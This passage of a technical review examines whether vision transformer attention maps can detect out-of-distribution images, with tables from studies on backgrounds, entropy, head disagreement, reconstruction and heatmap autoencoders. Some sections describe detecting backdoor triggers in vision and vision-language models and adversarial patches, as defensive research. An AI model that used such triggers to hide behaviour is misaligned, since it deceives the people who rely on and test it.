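| Dataset | Gain for known classes, in points | Gain for new classes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Cars | 8.8 | 15.4 |
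| Aircraft | 9.0 | 3.2 |

Some of the gain also came from classifying with the average of the remaining tokens instead of the class token alone.

### Familiar backgrounds without familiar objects

If a network relies on the background, an OOD image with a familiar background should be especially hard to detect. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in its training set appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their OOD test images were scenes of land and water without birds.

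ViTs were compared with BiT models, which are convolutional networks. All the models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The images were scored with the energy score, −log Σ exp(logit), which is high when all the logits are low.

| Model | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 91.0% | 56.8% |
| ViT-Small | 87.0% | 62.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 71.6% | 79.5% |
| Largest BiT model | 59.0% | 96.0% |

The larger ViTs did much better than the convolutional networks but still had trouble with familiar backgrounds. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the bird pictures, the ViT-Base detector would also accept 57% of the empty scenes.

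Vision transformers' advantage over convolutional networks was much smaller when the familiar context was not a separate part of the picture. Ghosal and colleagues trained another classifier to recognise grey hair in portraits, using a dataset where most people with grey hair were men. They used portraits of bald men as the OOD images. ViT-Base reached an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 85.3% for the largest BiT model.

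Pre-training seems to matter more than the transformer design. Ghosal and colleagues placed the same bird on land and on water, and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed. ViT-Base kept its prediction for 93.9% of the pairs. A DeiT model of the same design, pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, kept its prediction for only 71.9%. On the worst combination of bird and background, DeiT's accuracy was 44.6%, below the 50% expected by chance with two classes.

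They also examined attention in pictures that do contain birds, using attention rollout to mark the patches that received the most weight from other patches. In their examples, these patches showed beaks, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land. But the OOD scores are computed from the logits, so they do not show where attention goes when the bird is missing. The network could attend to the background in an empty scene and still produce low logits, and the energy score could then detect the image even if its attention map looked ordinary.

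### Training a network to ignore the background

In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at the same problem in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. They observed that ID and OOD images often share backgrounds, such as the branches and flowers around birds and butterflies, and that a trained ResNet responds to these backgrounds in both.

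Their method uses the background of the training images as a substitute for OOD data. It starts from a trained classifier and has three steps:

1. The network's last feature map holds one vector for each location in the image. They apply the classification head to each vector separately.
2. If a vector gives the image's true class a probability below a threshold, they treat it as background. The threshold is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.
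3. They train the network further with the usual classification loss plus the average of max(‖z‖ − μ, 0) over the background vectors z. This penalty shortens any background vector longer than the limit μ.

Ye and colleagues then applied an energy score with very large activations cut off. The first row below is an average over six OOD datasets. The other rows are for ImageNet-100, where the average covers four datasets. SUN contains images of scenes, and iNaturalist contains images of plants and animals.

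| Training data and OOD test | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, average | 88.3% | 92.3% | 50.6% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet-100, average | 90.5% | 94.0% | 44.1% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet-100, SUN | 90.0% | 95.1% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet-100, textures | 87.6% | 93.9% | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-100, iNaturalist | 94.4% | 94.2% | 30.6% | 34.6% |

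The large gain on SUN fits their explanation, because SUN scenes often resemble the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Detection also improved a lot on the texture images, although they share less background with the training set, so the penalty may reduce the network's response to unfamiliar patterns more generally. Step 2 would allow this, since it selects any region that gives little support to the true class, including unrecognised parts of the object.

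The paper includes heatmaps from before and after the extra training, and describes the red areas as the places the model attends to. The heatmaps show how strongly the network responds at each location (feature activation) rather than attention weights, which ResNets do not have. The study is good evidence that shared backgrounds make OOD images harder to detect, but it does not show how a ViT's attention map changes.

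### Layers, heads and whole datasets

Few studies seem to compare attention on known and unknown classes by layer and by head over whole datasets. Most of the available measurements are of ordinary images, but they help narrow down where attention could change on unfamiliar ones.

Some heads are unlikely to be useful for detecting unfamiliar images. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) found heads in the lower layers whose attention patterns are similar regardless of image content. Their patterns may well be similar for unfamiliar images too.

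*Teaching Matters* (2022) averaged the class token's attention map over 5,000 ImageNet images for every layer and head of several ViT-Base models. The averages tended to be central blobs for DINO and MoCo, which learn by comparing altered versions of images, and were more varied for MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Nozawa and colleagues also found central averages for DINOv2. Averages like these show where attention usually falls, but not whether it moves with the object. If most objects are centred, a head that follows them will have a similar average to one that always attends to the centre.

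Rammohan and colleagues measured attention in each layer of DINOv2 models with registers. In the small and base models, the share of patch attention inside the boxes was highest in the last layer. In the giant model, it peaked in layer 32 of 40 and fell by about 13 points on Waterbirds by the last layer. Over the same layers, the share of the class token's attention to the registers grew from 41% to 55%. An earlier layer may therefore be better for finding misplaced attention in a very large model.

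Without registers, the last layer was far worse. In the larger DINOv2 models, its highest attention weight fell outside the box in more than 80% of the images. Rammohan and colleagues attribute this to artefact tokens in the background. Because these artefacts dominate the attention map, it could look much the same for a known and an unknown object.

Attention can also differ between datasets for reasons other than new classes. In their measurements of the small DINOv2 model, the average entropy was 0.922 on ImageNet and 0.876 on Waterbirds, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.030. If the values are roughly normally distributed, entropy alone would separate the two datasets with an AUROC of about 83%. For the giant model, the averages were 0.935 and 0.931, which would give an AUROC of only about 56%. ImageNet also contains many birds, so the difference in the small model probably reflects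 how the pictures are composed. A researcher who used one of these datasets as ID and the other as OOD could easily mistake this difference for the detection of new classes.

A direct test would be to train a ViT from scratch on only some ImageNet classes. One could then compare its attention on images from those classes and from the held-out classes. The comparison could use three measures in each layer and head: the attention weight inside the objects' bounding boxes, the entropy of the attention, and the class token's weight on itself. The objects in the two groups should have similar sizes and positions, because both affect the attention map.

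### What each argument predicts

The two arguments lead to different predictions for new objects but largely the same predictions for textures. Recognising texture images from their attention maps does not show that a detector would recognise a new object. New objects on familiar backgrounds are a better test, because one argument predicts that attention will fall on the background and the other predicts an ordinary map. Images of familiar objects in a new style can be used to test for false alarms, since most researchers count them as ID.

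| Image | If attention depends on learned parts | If attention goes to any salient object |
|---|---|---|
| New object on a new background | Scattered, or on patches that resemble known parts | On the object, as in a familiar image |
| New object on a familiar background | Mostly on the background, unless the object shares parts with known classes | On the object, as in a familiar image |
| Familiar object in a new style, such as a sketch | On the object if its parts still match; otherwise scattered | On the object, as in a familiar image |
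| Texture without an object | Scattered, or on patches that resemble known parts | Scattered or near the centre, since nothing stands out |

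## Computing an out-of-distribution score from attention weights

A detector has to reduce the 196 weights in an attention map to one score per image. The score can measure how widely the weights are spread, how much they differ between heads, how far the map is from those of familiar images, how much the map changes when another network reconstructs the image, or the shape of the graph the weights form. Researchers designed most of these scores for other tasks, especially detecting images that an attacker has altered. A score that detects altered images may not detect unfamiliar ones, because some attacks are designed to redirect attention, whereas an unfamiliar photograph may leave it unchanged.

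### Entropy

The simplest score is the normalised entropy used earlier to compare heads, s(x) = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n, where the pᵢ are the class token's attention weights on the n patches, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is high when attention is scattered, which is one change an unfamiliar object might cause. The detector needs in-distribution images only to set the threshold.

Entropy does not depend on which patches receive the weight. With four patches, the map [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] has a normalised entropy of 0.68 wherever the 0.7 falls. This helps when familiar objects appear in different parts of the frame. But the score also stays the same if attention moves from a truck to an equally compact region of sky. In the earlier example with 196 patches, misplaced attention had a higher entropy than attention on the truck only because the sky covered more patches and matched the query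 less strongly.

Low entropy is not a reliable sign of recognition either. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) describes ViT heads that put most of their attention on a few background patches. The paper's hypothesis is that this lets a head output almost nothing when no update is useful. The head's weights must still add up to 1, but its output is close to zero if the weight goes to patches with very small value vectors. Such a head could have low entropy because the image contains nothing relevant to it.

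An unfamiliar image might therefore raise the entropy of some heads and lower that of others. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting when a vision-language model hallucinates, or describes something that is not in the picture. Within a single test setting, the same attention feature could indicate hallucination in one head and its absence in another. The relationship between hallucination and attention to the image also reversed between two test sets. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered the AUROC in every setting.

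One way to handle this is to count departures in both directions, separately for each head:

s(x) = Σₕ ((Hₕ(x) − μₕ) / σₕ)².

Here Hₕ(x) is the entropy of head h, and μₕ and σₕ are its mean and standard deviation on ID images. This score does not assume a direction for the change in entropy. However, it weights uninformative heads as heavily as useful ones, and if several heads respond alike, it counts the same change several times.

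The normal level of entropy depends heavily on the training method. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT with eight layers of eight heads on CIFAR-100. They tried every combination of three techniques:

- AutoAugment alters the colours and geometry of the training pictures.
- Label smoothing makes the target probabilities less extreme.
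- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area.

They then averaged each head's entropy over 5,000 test images, using the rows of the patch tokens and leaving out the class token. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the 64 heads.

| Techniques | Test accuracy | Lowest head entropy | Highest head entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
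| None | 48.5% | 0.551 | 0.958 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.635 | 0.948 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.763 | 0.986 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.096 | 0.941 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.047 | 0.975 |

An average entropy of 0.3 would be far below that of any head in the model trained without these techniques, but within the range of the models trained with CutMix. Comparing accuracy would not reveal this difference, since the models trained with AutoAugment alone and CutMix alone were almost equally accurate. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify from parts of a picture, which makes heads in the early layers more likely to concentrate on small neighbourhoods. They trained each model only once and used a single small architecture, so the exact figures may not hold for a ViT-Base. Still, a detector's entropy threshold should be calculated from the model in use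 and recalculated whenever that model is retrained.

They also measured how far each head attends, because entropy is 0 whether a head puts all its weight on a neighbouring patch or on a distant corner. Like Gosthipaty and Paul, they weighted the distances between patches by attention, and they divided the resulting attention distance by the diagonal of the grid. The lowest average for any head was 0.316 without the three techniques and 0.008 with all three.

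*EntropyScan* (2026) uses attention entropy to judge whole models rather than single images. It looks for backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker has trained into a model, in large vision-language models. The score is the Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1), averaged over heads and generation steps. With q = 2, it is 0.48 for the map [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] and 0.75 for an even spread over four patches. The method relies on a compromised model having abnormal attention for a given input, whereas OOD detection needs a sound model to have abnormal attention when the input is unfamiliar.

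### Disagreement between heads

A detector can also compare the attention heads with one another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *DetectViT* to find images containing a backdoor trigger, the pattern that makes a compromised model give the attacker's chosen answer. They expected a conspicuous trigger to draw all the heads to the same spot, and a faint pattern over the whole image to affect some heads much more than others.

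They compute two scores from the class token's patch weights. The consistency score measures how much the heads overlap. For each layer, it is the average cosine similarity between the maps of all pairs of heads:

c = average over h < h′ of (aₕ · aₕ′) / (‖aₕ‖ ‖aₕ′‖).

The entropy variance score measures how unequal the heads are in concentration. For a layer with K heads, whose entropies Hₕ have the mean H̄, it is

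v = (1/K) Σₕ (Hₕ − H̄)².

For each score, they take the highest value in any layer. They flag an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

| Attack | Trigger | Triggers detected | False alarms | Detected by consistency alone | Detected by entropy variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Small patch in a corner | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 80.4% |
| TrojViT | Several small patches | 90.8% | 5.9% | 90.4% | 44.2% |
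| BadCLIP | Small patch in the centre | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 89.5% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.0% |

These are strong results for backdoor triggers, and they show that head disagreement can contain information that neither score captures alone. But the experiments also give reason to doubt that head disagreement detects unfamiliar photographs. Huang and colleagues used 128 ordinary photographs from a dataset other than the model's own to set each threshold three standard deviations above the average score. This procedure relies on unaltered photographs receiving similar scores whether or not they are familiar.

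If the assumption held exactly and the scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than 0.15% of familiar photographs would exceed each threshold. For the BadViT model, which classifies the 101 object categories of Caltech-101, the false-alarm rate was 1.6% when the thresholds came from photographs of plants and animals, and 9.4% when they came from photographs of food. The scores therefore did differ between datasets, but a detector that treated high scores as a sign of unfamiliarity would flag familiar photographs more often than photographs of food. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well either score separates ID from OOD photographs. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a backdoor that natural OOD features activate.

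The formulas help explain why the direction is uncertain. Two heads that both spread their attention evenly over the picture have a cosine similarity of 1, as do two heads that concentrate on the same patch. Scattered attention can therefore raise the consistency score as much as a trigger can. The score also has little room to rise, because in the three models with patch triggers, the average consistency for clean images already peaked at 0.84 to 0.93.

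The entropy variance can rise or fall when an image contains an unfamiliar object. Suppose two heads have normalised entropies of 0.6 and 0.9 for familiar images, which gives a variance of 0.0225. If the object causes the first head's attention to spread out, raising its entropy to 0.9, the variance falls to 0. If only the second head's entropy rises, from 0.9 to 1, the variance rises to 0.04.

### Distance from typical attention maps

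Another approach is to average the maps of many ID images into a template ā and measure the distance of a new map a(x) from it:

s(x) = ‖a(x) − ā‖.

Averaging the training images' attention maps into a single template works poorly when objects appear in different places. Suppose that each image has four patches, and the object is in patch 1 in half of the training images and in patch 3 in the other half. The object's patch always receives a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The template is then [0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1], which resembles neither of the two attention maps in the training set.

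A detector can store the training maps and measure the distance to the nearest one instead of the distance to their average. The table compares both distances with entropy.

| Image | Entropy | Distance from template | Distance from nearest training map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object in patch 1 or 3 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Familiar object in patch 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar object, attention on background in patch 2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
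| Unfamiliar object, attention scattered evenly | 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The scattered map is closer to the template than the familiar maps are, so the template score would rank it as the most familiar. The nearest-map score handles this case correctly, but it gives a familiar object in a new position the same score as attention on the background. To avoid such false alarms, the training maps would have to cover the possible positions, sizes and outlines of the objects. A coarser grid would reduce the effect of small shifts but lose detail.

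Centred photographs make a template seem more effective than it is. If the template is a central blob, the score depends largely on composition, because an unfamiliar object in the middle of the image will match the template as closely as a familiar one would, and a familiar object near the edge will match it less closely.

Comparing summaries of the maps instead of individual patches reduces the problem of position. Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, do this with each head's attention distance. If D̄ₕ is the average for head h over clean images and Dₕ(x) is its value for a new image, the score is

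s(x) = Σₕ |D̄ₕ − Dₕ(x)|,

with the sum running over all the heads in all the layers. Moving an object across the frame may change this score very little. The absolute value also counts both increases and decreases, although heads whose distances naturally vary a lot can dominate the sum.

The score was designed for adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. Measurements of the input and output separated clean from adversarial images better than measurements from inside the network, such as this score. For example, adversarial images had more energy in their low frequencies than clean images, and the classifier spread its probability for them over more classes.

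The score may be even less suitable for unfamiliar objects, because it uses the attention between patches, which did not clearly differ between Koner and colleagues' truck and mountain pictures. A version for OOD detection could instead use the spread of the class token's row of attention weights around its own centre.

### Change after reconstruction

Instead of comparing an image's map with those of other images, a detector can compare it with the map of an altered copy of the same image. The object is in the same place in both, so the problem with templates does not arise. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, use this idea to detect adversarial images:

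1. They hide a random half of the patches and fill them in with a masked autoencoder, a network that they trained on clean images to predict hidden patches from visible ones.
2. They run the original image x and the rebuilt image x′ through the classifier.
3. For both images, they compute attention rollout up to a chosen layer l and take the class token's row, rₗ.
4. The score is the distance between the two rows, s(x) = ‖rₗ(x) − rₗ(x′)‖.

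This differs from training an autoencoder on the heatmaps themselves, because here the autoencoder rebuilds the picture.

Another version compares the class token's vectors at the same layer instead of its attention. The table shows the AUROC of both versions on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and that of a simpler score, the error of the rebuilt pixels. CaiT is a ViT variant that adds the class token only in its later layers. PGD and CW add faint changes calculated from the classifier under attack, while SGM calculates them from a different network. Patch-Fool alters only four of the 196 patches and uses the attention weights to design the change.

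| Attack | ViT, attention | ViT, class token vector | ViT, pixel error | CaiT, attention | CaiT, class token vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.5% | 100.0% | 89.9% | 79.0% | 100.0% |
| CW | 94.2% | 98.9% | 62.7% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| SGM | 90.9% | 96.3% | 87.6% | 70.9% | 98.1% |
| Patch-Fool | 99.4% | 78.0% | 66.8% | 68.7% | 90.1% |

Attention clearly adds information beyond the pixel error, which comes from the same rebuilt images. With the standard ViT, it beats the class token's vector by a wide margin on Patch-Fool, an attack that targets attention. The vector does better on the other three attacks with that model, and on all four with CaiT and DeiT. With DeiT, the vector's AUROC is at least 99.0%, while that of attention ranges from 84.5% to 97.3%.

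The best layer also varied by dataset. Sun and colleagues chose the layer that worked best against one simple attack on validation images, then used it for all the other attacks. This was the last layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but the second layer for Tiny-ImageNet.

The tests covered only adversarial images, and there is reason to expect weaker results on unfamiliar photographs. An adversarial image contains an added pattern that misleads the classifier, and the autoencoder removes part of this pattern when it redraws half of the patches. An ordinary photograph has no such pattern, so its attention map should change only if the autoencoder redraws it badly. That might happen with an unfamiliar object, but the autoencoder still copies half of the patches unchanged and may predict many of the others from their neighbours. It could therefore redraw a strange object against a plain wall more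 accurately than a familiar object in a crowded street.

*Surprised by Attention* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) also compares an observed attention pattern with an expected one, but to detect faults in time series of vehicle sensor readings, such as a steering command that the car does not follow. The system predicts the next query vectors from earlier readings, compares them with the actual ones, and adds the mismatch to the error in reconstructing the readings.

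They also tried adding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights from the actual and the predicted queries. This divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is 0 when the weights p and q are identical. They left it out of the default score because it gave no consistent improvement. On the 20 series used for tuning, the AUROC was 86.1% without it and 86.0% with it, and the AUPR was 55.8% without it and 55.4% with it.

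The likely reason is redundancy, since the size of the query mismatch and the attention divergence tended to rise together, with a median rank correlation of 0.68 across the series. Predicting attention maps directly, or predicting keys, values or hidden states, lowered the AUPR to about 40% compared with predicting queries. The experiment supports using queries in this system, but it does not show that attention is a worse target than keys, values or hidden states.

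### The shape of the attention graph

Topological scores describe how tokens connect to one another, regardless of their positions. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) applies them to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The paper directly tests attention for OOD detection, but on text rather than images.

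They turn each head's attention matrix into a graph with one point per token. If token i gives token j a weight of wᵢⱼ, the distance between the two is

d(i, j) = 1 − max(wᵢⱼ, wⱼᵢ),

so strong attention in either direction makes them close. They then raise a distance threshold from 0 and connect every pair of tokens whose distance falls below it. Groups of tokens merge as the threshold rises, and loops appear and later fill in.

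For example, if the larger of the two attention weights between each pair of tokens is 0.6 for A and B, 0.3 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C, then subtracting each weight from 1 gives distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The three tokens start as separate groups. As the threshold rises, A and B merge at 0.4, and C joins them at 0.7. These two thresholds are features of the graph, and reordering the tokens doesn't change them.

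Pollano and colleagues compute three numbers for each of four kinds of feature (groups, loops and two kinds of higher-dimensional hole). These are the entropy of the features' lifetimes and two measures of their size. This gives 12 numbers per attention head and 1,728 per text. A text's OOD score is the distance from its list of numbers to that of the fifth-nearest ID text. For comparison, they compute the same distance with BERT's class token vectors.

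The ID texts were headlines and summaries of HuffPost news articles about politics and entertainment. The table gives the AUROC on three OOD sets for the original BERT and for a version trained further to classify the ID articles.

| OOD texts | Original BERT, attention graph | Original BERT, class token vector | Further trained, attention graph | Further trained, class token vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
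| Film reviews from IMDB | 94.0% | 68.0% | 95.8% | 77.1% |
| News summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail | 57.2% | 87.5% | 55.1% | 94.7% |
| HuffPost articles about business | 52.7% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 88.4% |

Attention features detected film reviews clearly better than class token vectors did, but they did worse on both sets of news. Using a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features normally vary together, did not change which did better on each dataset. Pollano and colleagues attribute this pattern to the difference between structure and meaning. Many film reviews have unusual punctuation and sentence structure, which change the attention graph, but their topic is close to entertainment news, so their class token vectors resemble those of the ID texts. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries have different topics but resemble the ID texts in structure and length.

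Text length could explain some of the success on film reviews, because a longer text produces a graph with more points. The study did not compare its results with a score based on length alone. The number of tokens cannot distinguish between images in a ViT-Base with the usual settings, because it is always 197.

If the same division holds for images, topological scores would detect textures and unusual layouts more easily than a new animal in an ordinary photograph. They would also stay the same if attention moved from an object to the background without changing the pattern of connections. Applying them to a ViT would require whole attention matrices, because the class token's row only connects one point to all the others and so contains no loops. A full matrix gives 19,306 distances per head.

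### Heatmaps that do not come from attention

Some studies detect OOD images with heatmaps that look like attention maps but are calculated differently. Their results are good evidence that those calculations can detect OOD images, but should not count as evidence that attention weights can.

For a convolutional network, *GAIA* (2023) uses gradients to measure how the predicted class's logit would respond to a small change at each position of the internal feature maps. Tools for explaining predictions often draw heatmaps from such gradients. In the paper's examples, the heatmap marks the object in a familiar image but has no clear meaning in an unfamiliar one.

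One version of the score, GAIA-Z, counts gradients that are not zero. For feature map k in layer l, let εₖₗ be the share of positions with a non-zero gradient. The score combines all of these shares:

s(x) = √(Σ εₖₗ²).

Unfamiliar images produced far fewer zero gradients, especially in deep layers, so their scores were higher. The other version, GAIA-A, averages the gradient between each internal feature map and the last one, then divides the size of this average by the square root of the average gradient between the last feature map and the output.

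Neither version needs ID images or further training to compute its score. *GAIA* reports that GAIA-Z reduced the average FPR95 by 23.1% on CIFAR-10 and 45.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with advanced methods that also leave the classifier unchanged. GAIA-A worked better on ImageNet. Counting zeros suits networks with ReLU units, which often have gradients of exactly zero. ViTs use smooth functions, so a version for attention weights would probably need to count gradients below some cutoff as zero. Such a version would also depend on the classifier's output, like the gradient-weighted attention maps described earlier.

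Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second network, a decoder, to produce a heatmap from the classifier's final internal vector and predicted class. For an in-distribution (ID) image, the target heatmap is empty. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) training image, the target is the difference between that image and the closest ID image of the predicted class. The OOD score is the heatmap's average intensity over all pixels.

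The table compares the decoder with the highest softmax probability and ReAct, both computed on ResNet classifiers. ReAct is an energy score computed after capping very large activations. The figures are averages over several OOD datasets.

| Training data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ReAct | AUROC, decoder | FPR95, ReAct | FPR95, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 91.7% | 96.5% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
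| CIFAR-100 | 79.3% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 52.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72.2% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 61.1% | 54.7% |

The comparison favours the decoder because it was trained on OOD images and the other scores were not. The CIFAR decoders were trained on 10,000 such images, and for one type of classifier the results were considerably worse with fewer. For Tiny-ImageNet, the OOD training images were scenes from Places365, and one of the three test sets, SUN, also consists of scenes.

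The heatmaps also respond to changes in appearance. When Hornauer and Belagiannis made a picture of a horse much brighter, the decoder marked most of it, but not the head, as unfamiliar. They consider this correct because the features become harder to recognise, but under the more common convention for covariate shift it would be a false alarm.

The decoder uses only one vector and a class label to compute a heatmap with as many pixels as the picture. The result shows how much information the decoder can extract from that vector when it trains on OOD images. An attention-based detector that also trains on OOD images should therefore be compared with a decoder or classifier that trains on the same images but takes only the network's final vector as input.

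## Training an autoencoder to reconstruct attention heatmaps

An autoencoder can learn what the attention maps of familiar images look like, without a fixed template or any OOD images for training. Cultrera, Seidenari and Del Bimbo (2023) built such a detector in *Leveraging Visual Attention for out-of-Distribution Detection* and reported an AUROC of 100% on standard benchmarks. Their study appears to be the most direct test so far of whether a ViT's attention maps can be used to detect OOD images. They were motivated by wildlife monitoring, where automatic cameras photograph species missing from the classifier's training set, and wanted a detector that works alongside an existing classifier and needs only that classifier's training images.

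### From photograph to score

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a ViT on the ID images. The network starts from pre-training on ImageNet-21k and uses the standard grid of 14 by 14 patches.
2. Extract the class token's heatmap for each image and resize it to 128 by 128 grey pixels.
3. Train an autoencoder on the heatmaps of the ID training images.
4. For a new image, run its heatmap h through the autoencoder and use the error of the reconstruction ĥ as the OOD score.

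The autoencoder's training minimises the mean squared error, so the score is

s(x) = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²,

where N is the number of pixels, 16,384. The autoencoder receives only the heatmap and never the photograph.

Cultrera and colleagues do not say which layer the heatmap comes from, how they combine the heads or how they scale the brightness. Someone repeating the experiment from the paper alone could therefore get quite different maps.

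The autoencoder is convolutional, so it applies small learned filters across the whole map. Its encoder has nine layers, four of which each halve the map's width and height, taking them from 128 to 8. The encoder's last layer reduces the remaining 2,048 numbers to 512, which form the bottleneck. Nine decoder layers then turn these 512 numbers back into a heatmap.

### When the error rises and when it does not

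Training reduces the reconstruction error only on familiar maps, so the autoencoder may reconstruct a map with a different pattern badly. For example, suppose again that each map has four patches and that attention in familiar images falls mostly on either patch 1 or patch 3. An autoencoder with a bottleneck of one number, t, can learn to output [0.4 + t, 0.1, 0.4 − t, 0.1] for every map, with the t that fits that map best.

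| Map | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] | [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] | 0 |
| Attention on patch 2: [0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1] | [0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1] | 0.135 |
| Attention scattered: [0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25] | [0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1] | 0.023 |
| Attention split: [0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1] | [0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1] | 0 |
| Attention more concentrated: [0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.1] | [0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.1] | 0 |

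The error reveals misplaced attention clearly and scattered attention more weakly. It misses the last two maps completely, although neither occurred in training. One lies between the familiar maps and the other beyond them, but both fit the rule the autoencoder learned. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) analyses both kinds of failure and warns that autoencoders can miss even obvious anomalies. It advises users to at least check whether their autoencoder accurately reconstructs inputs far outside the range of its training data.

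A bottleneck is supposed to stop the autoencoder from copying its input. With a bottleneck of four numbers, the autoencoder in the example could copy every map, so the error would always be 0. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) points out that most earlier work justified the bottleneck by analogy and did not test autoencoders without one.

The bottleneck used by Cultrera and colleagues is too wide to force any compression. It holds 512 numbers, while all 16,384 pixels of a heatmap come from only 196 attention weights, so it could store every weight exactly.

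This does not mean that the autoencoder learned to copy. Training rewards it only for reconstructing familiar maps, and its filters may fail on other patterns. But the detector then depends on that failure, which could change with the amount of data or the length of training. One could test for copying by shuffling the patches of familiar maps. If the reconstruction error hardly rose, the autoencoder would be reconstructing almost any map.

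The error also depends on properties of the map that are largely unrelated to how familiar the image is. If a map and its reconstruction both become half as bright, the error falls to a quarter. Without rescaling, an unfamiliar image could therefore get a low score because the class token puts more weight on itself and less on the patches. Conversely, a familiar photograph with several animals may produce a complicated map that is hard to reconstruct.

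### Results on camera-trap photographs

For a realistic test, Cultrera and colleagues collected WildCapture, a set of more than 60,000 photographs of 15 species from camera traps, which take pictures automatically. Its AI4Europe catalogue entry, *Dataset for Out-of-distribution detection*, lists species including wolves, badgers, wild boar, domestic dogs and three kinds of deer. Experts labelled the photographs, which were taken both by day and at night. For training, the researchers cropped the pictures using boxes drawn around the animals by MegaDetector, an animal-finding program. Cropping should reduce the influence of the background.

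They split the species at random into ID and OOD groups, but did not specify how many they held out. The fine-tuned ViT classified the ID species with 94.3% accuracy. They used Caltech Camera Traps as a second OOD set, after removing the classes that overlapped with the ID species.

| Score | AUROC, held-out species | AUPR, held-out species | AUROC, Caltech | AUPR, Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
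| Highest softmax probability | 57.4% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 68.1% |
| Ensemble of two networks | 41.3% | 90.9% | 53.4% | 84.7% |
| Heatmap autoencoder | 92.6% | 92.3% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The heatmap autoencoder did far better than the softmax score from the same classifier. The held-out species are the more informative test because they come from the same collection as the ID species. The Caltech photographs also come from other cameras and places, which may explain part of the higher AUROC.

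The softmax score was an unusually weak baseline, however. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem with cropped camera-trap photographs from Africa. Its classifiers recognised buffalo, elephants, lions, leopards and rhinos, and the OOD images showed six other species, such as cheetahs and zebras. With a frozen ViT pre-trained on ImageNet, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 74.4%, and the best score tested reached 82.4%. The heatmap autoencoder's 92.6% is still higher, but the two studies used different animals, and Muthivhi and colleagues deliberately chose OOD species that resemble the ID ones.

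The AUPRs for the held-out species can't be compared. With the usual calculation, the ensemble can have an AUROC of 41.3% and an AUPR of 90.9% only if at least 89% of the test images belong to the target group. But with that proportion, even the worst possible ranking would give an AUPR of about 73%, well above the softmax score's 61.5%. The two AUPRs must therefore come from different test images or target groups, unless one of the figures is a mistake.

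### Perfect scores on CIFAR

Cultrera and colleagues also trained separate detectors for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested each against the other dataset and SVHN. The classifiers were 97.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 89.8% accurate on CIFAR-100.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
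| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 100.00% | 100.00% |

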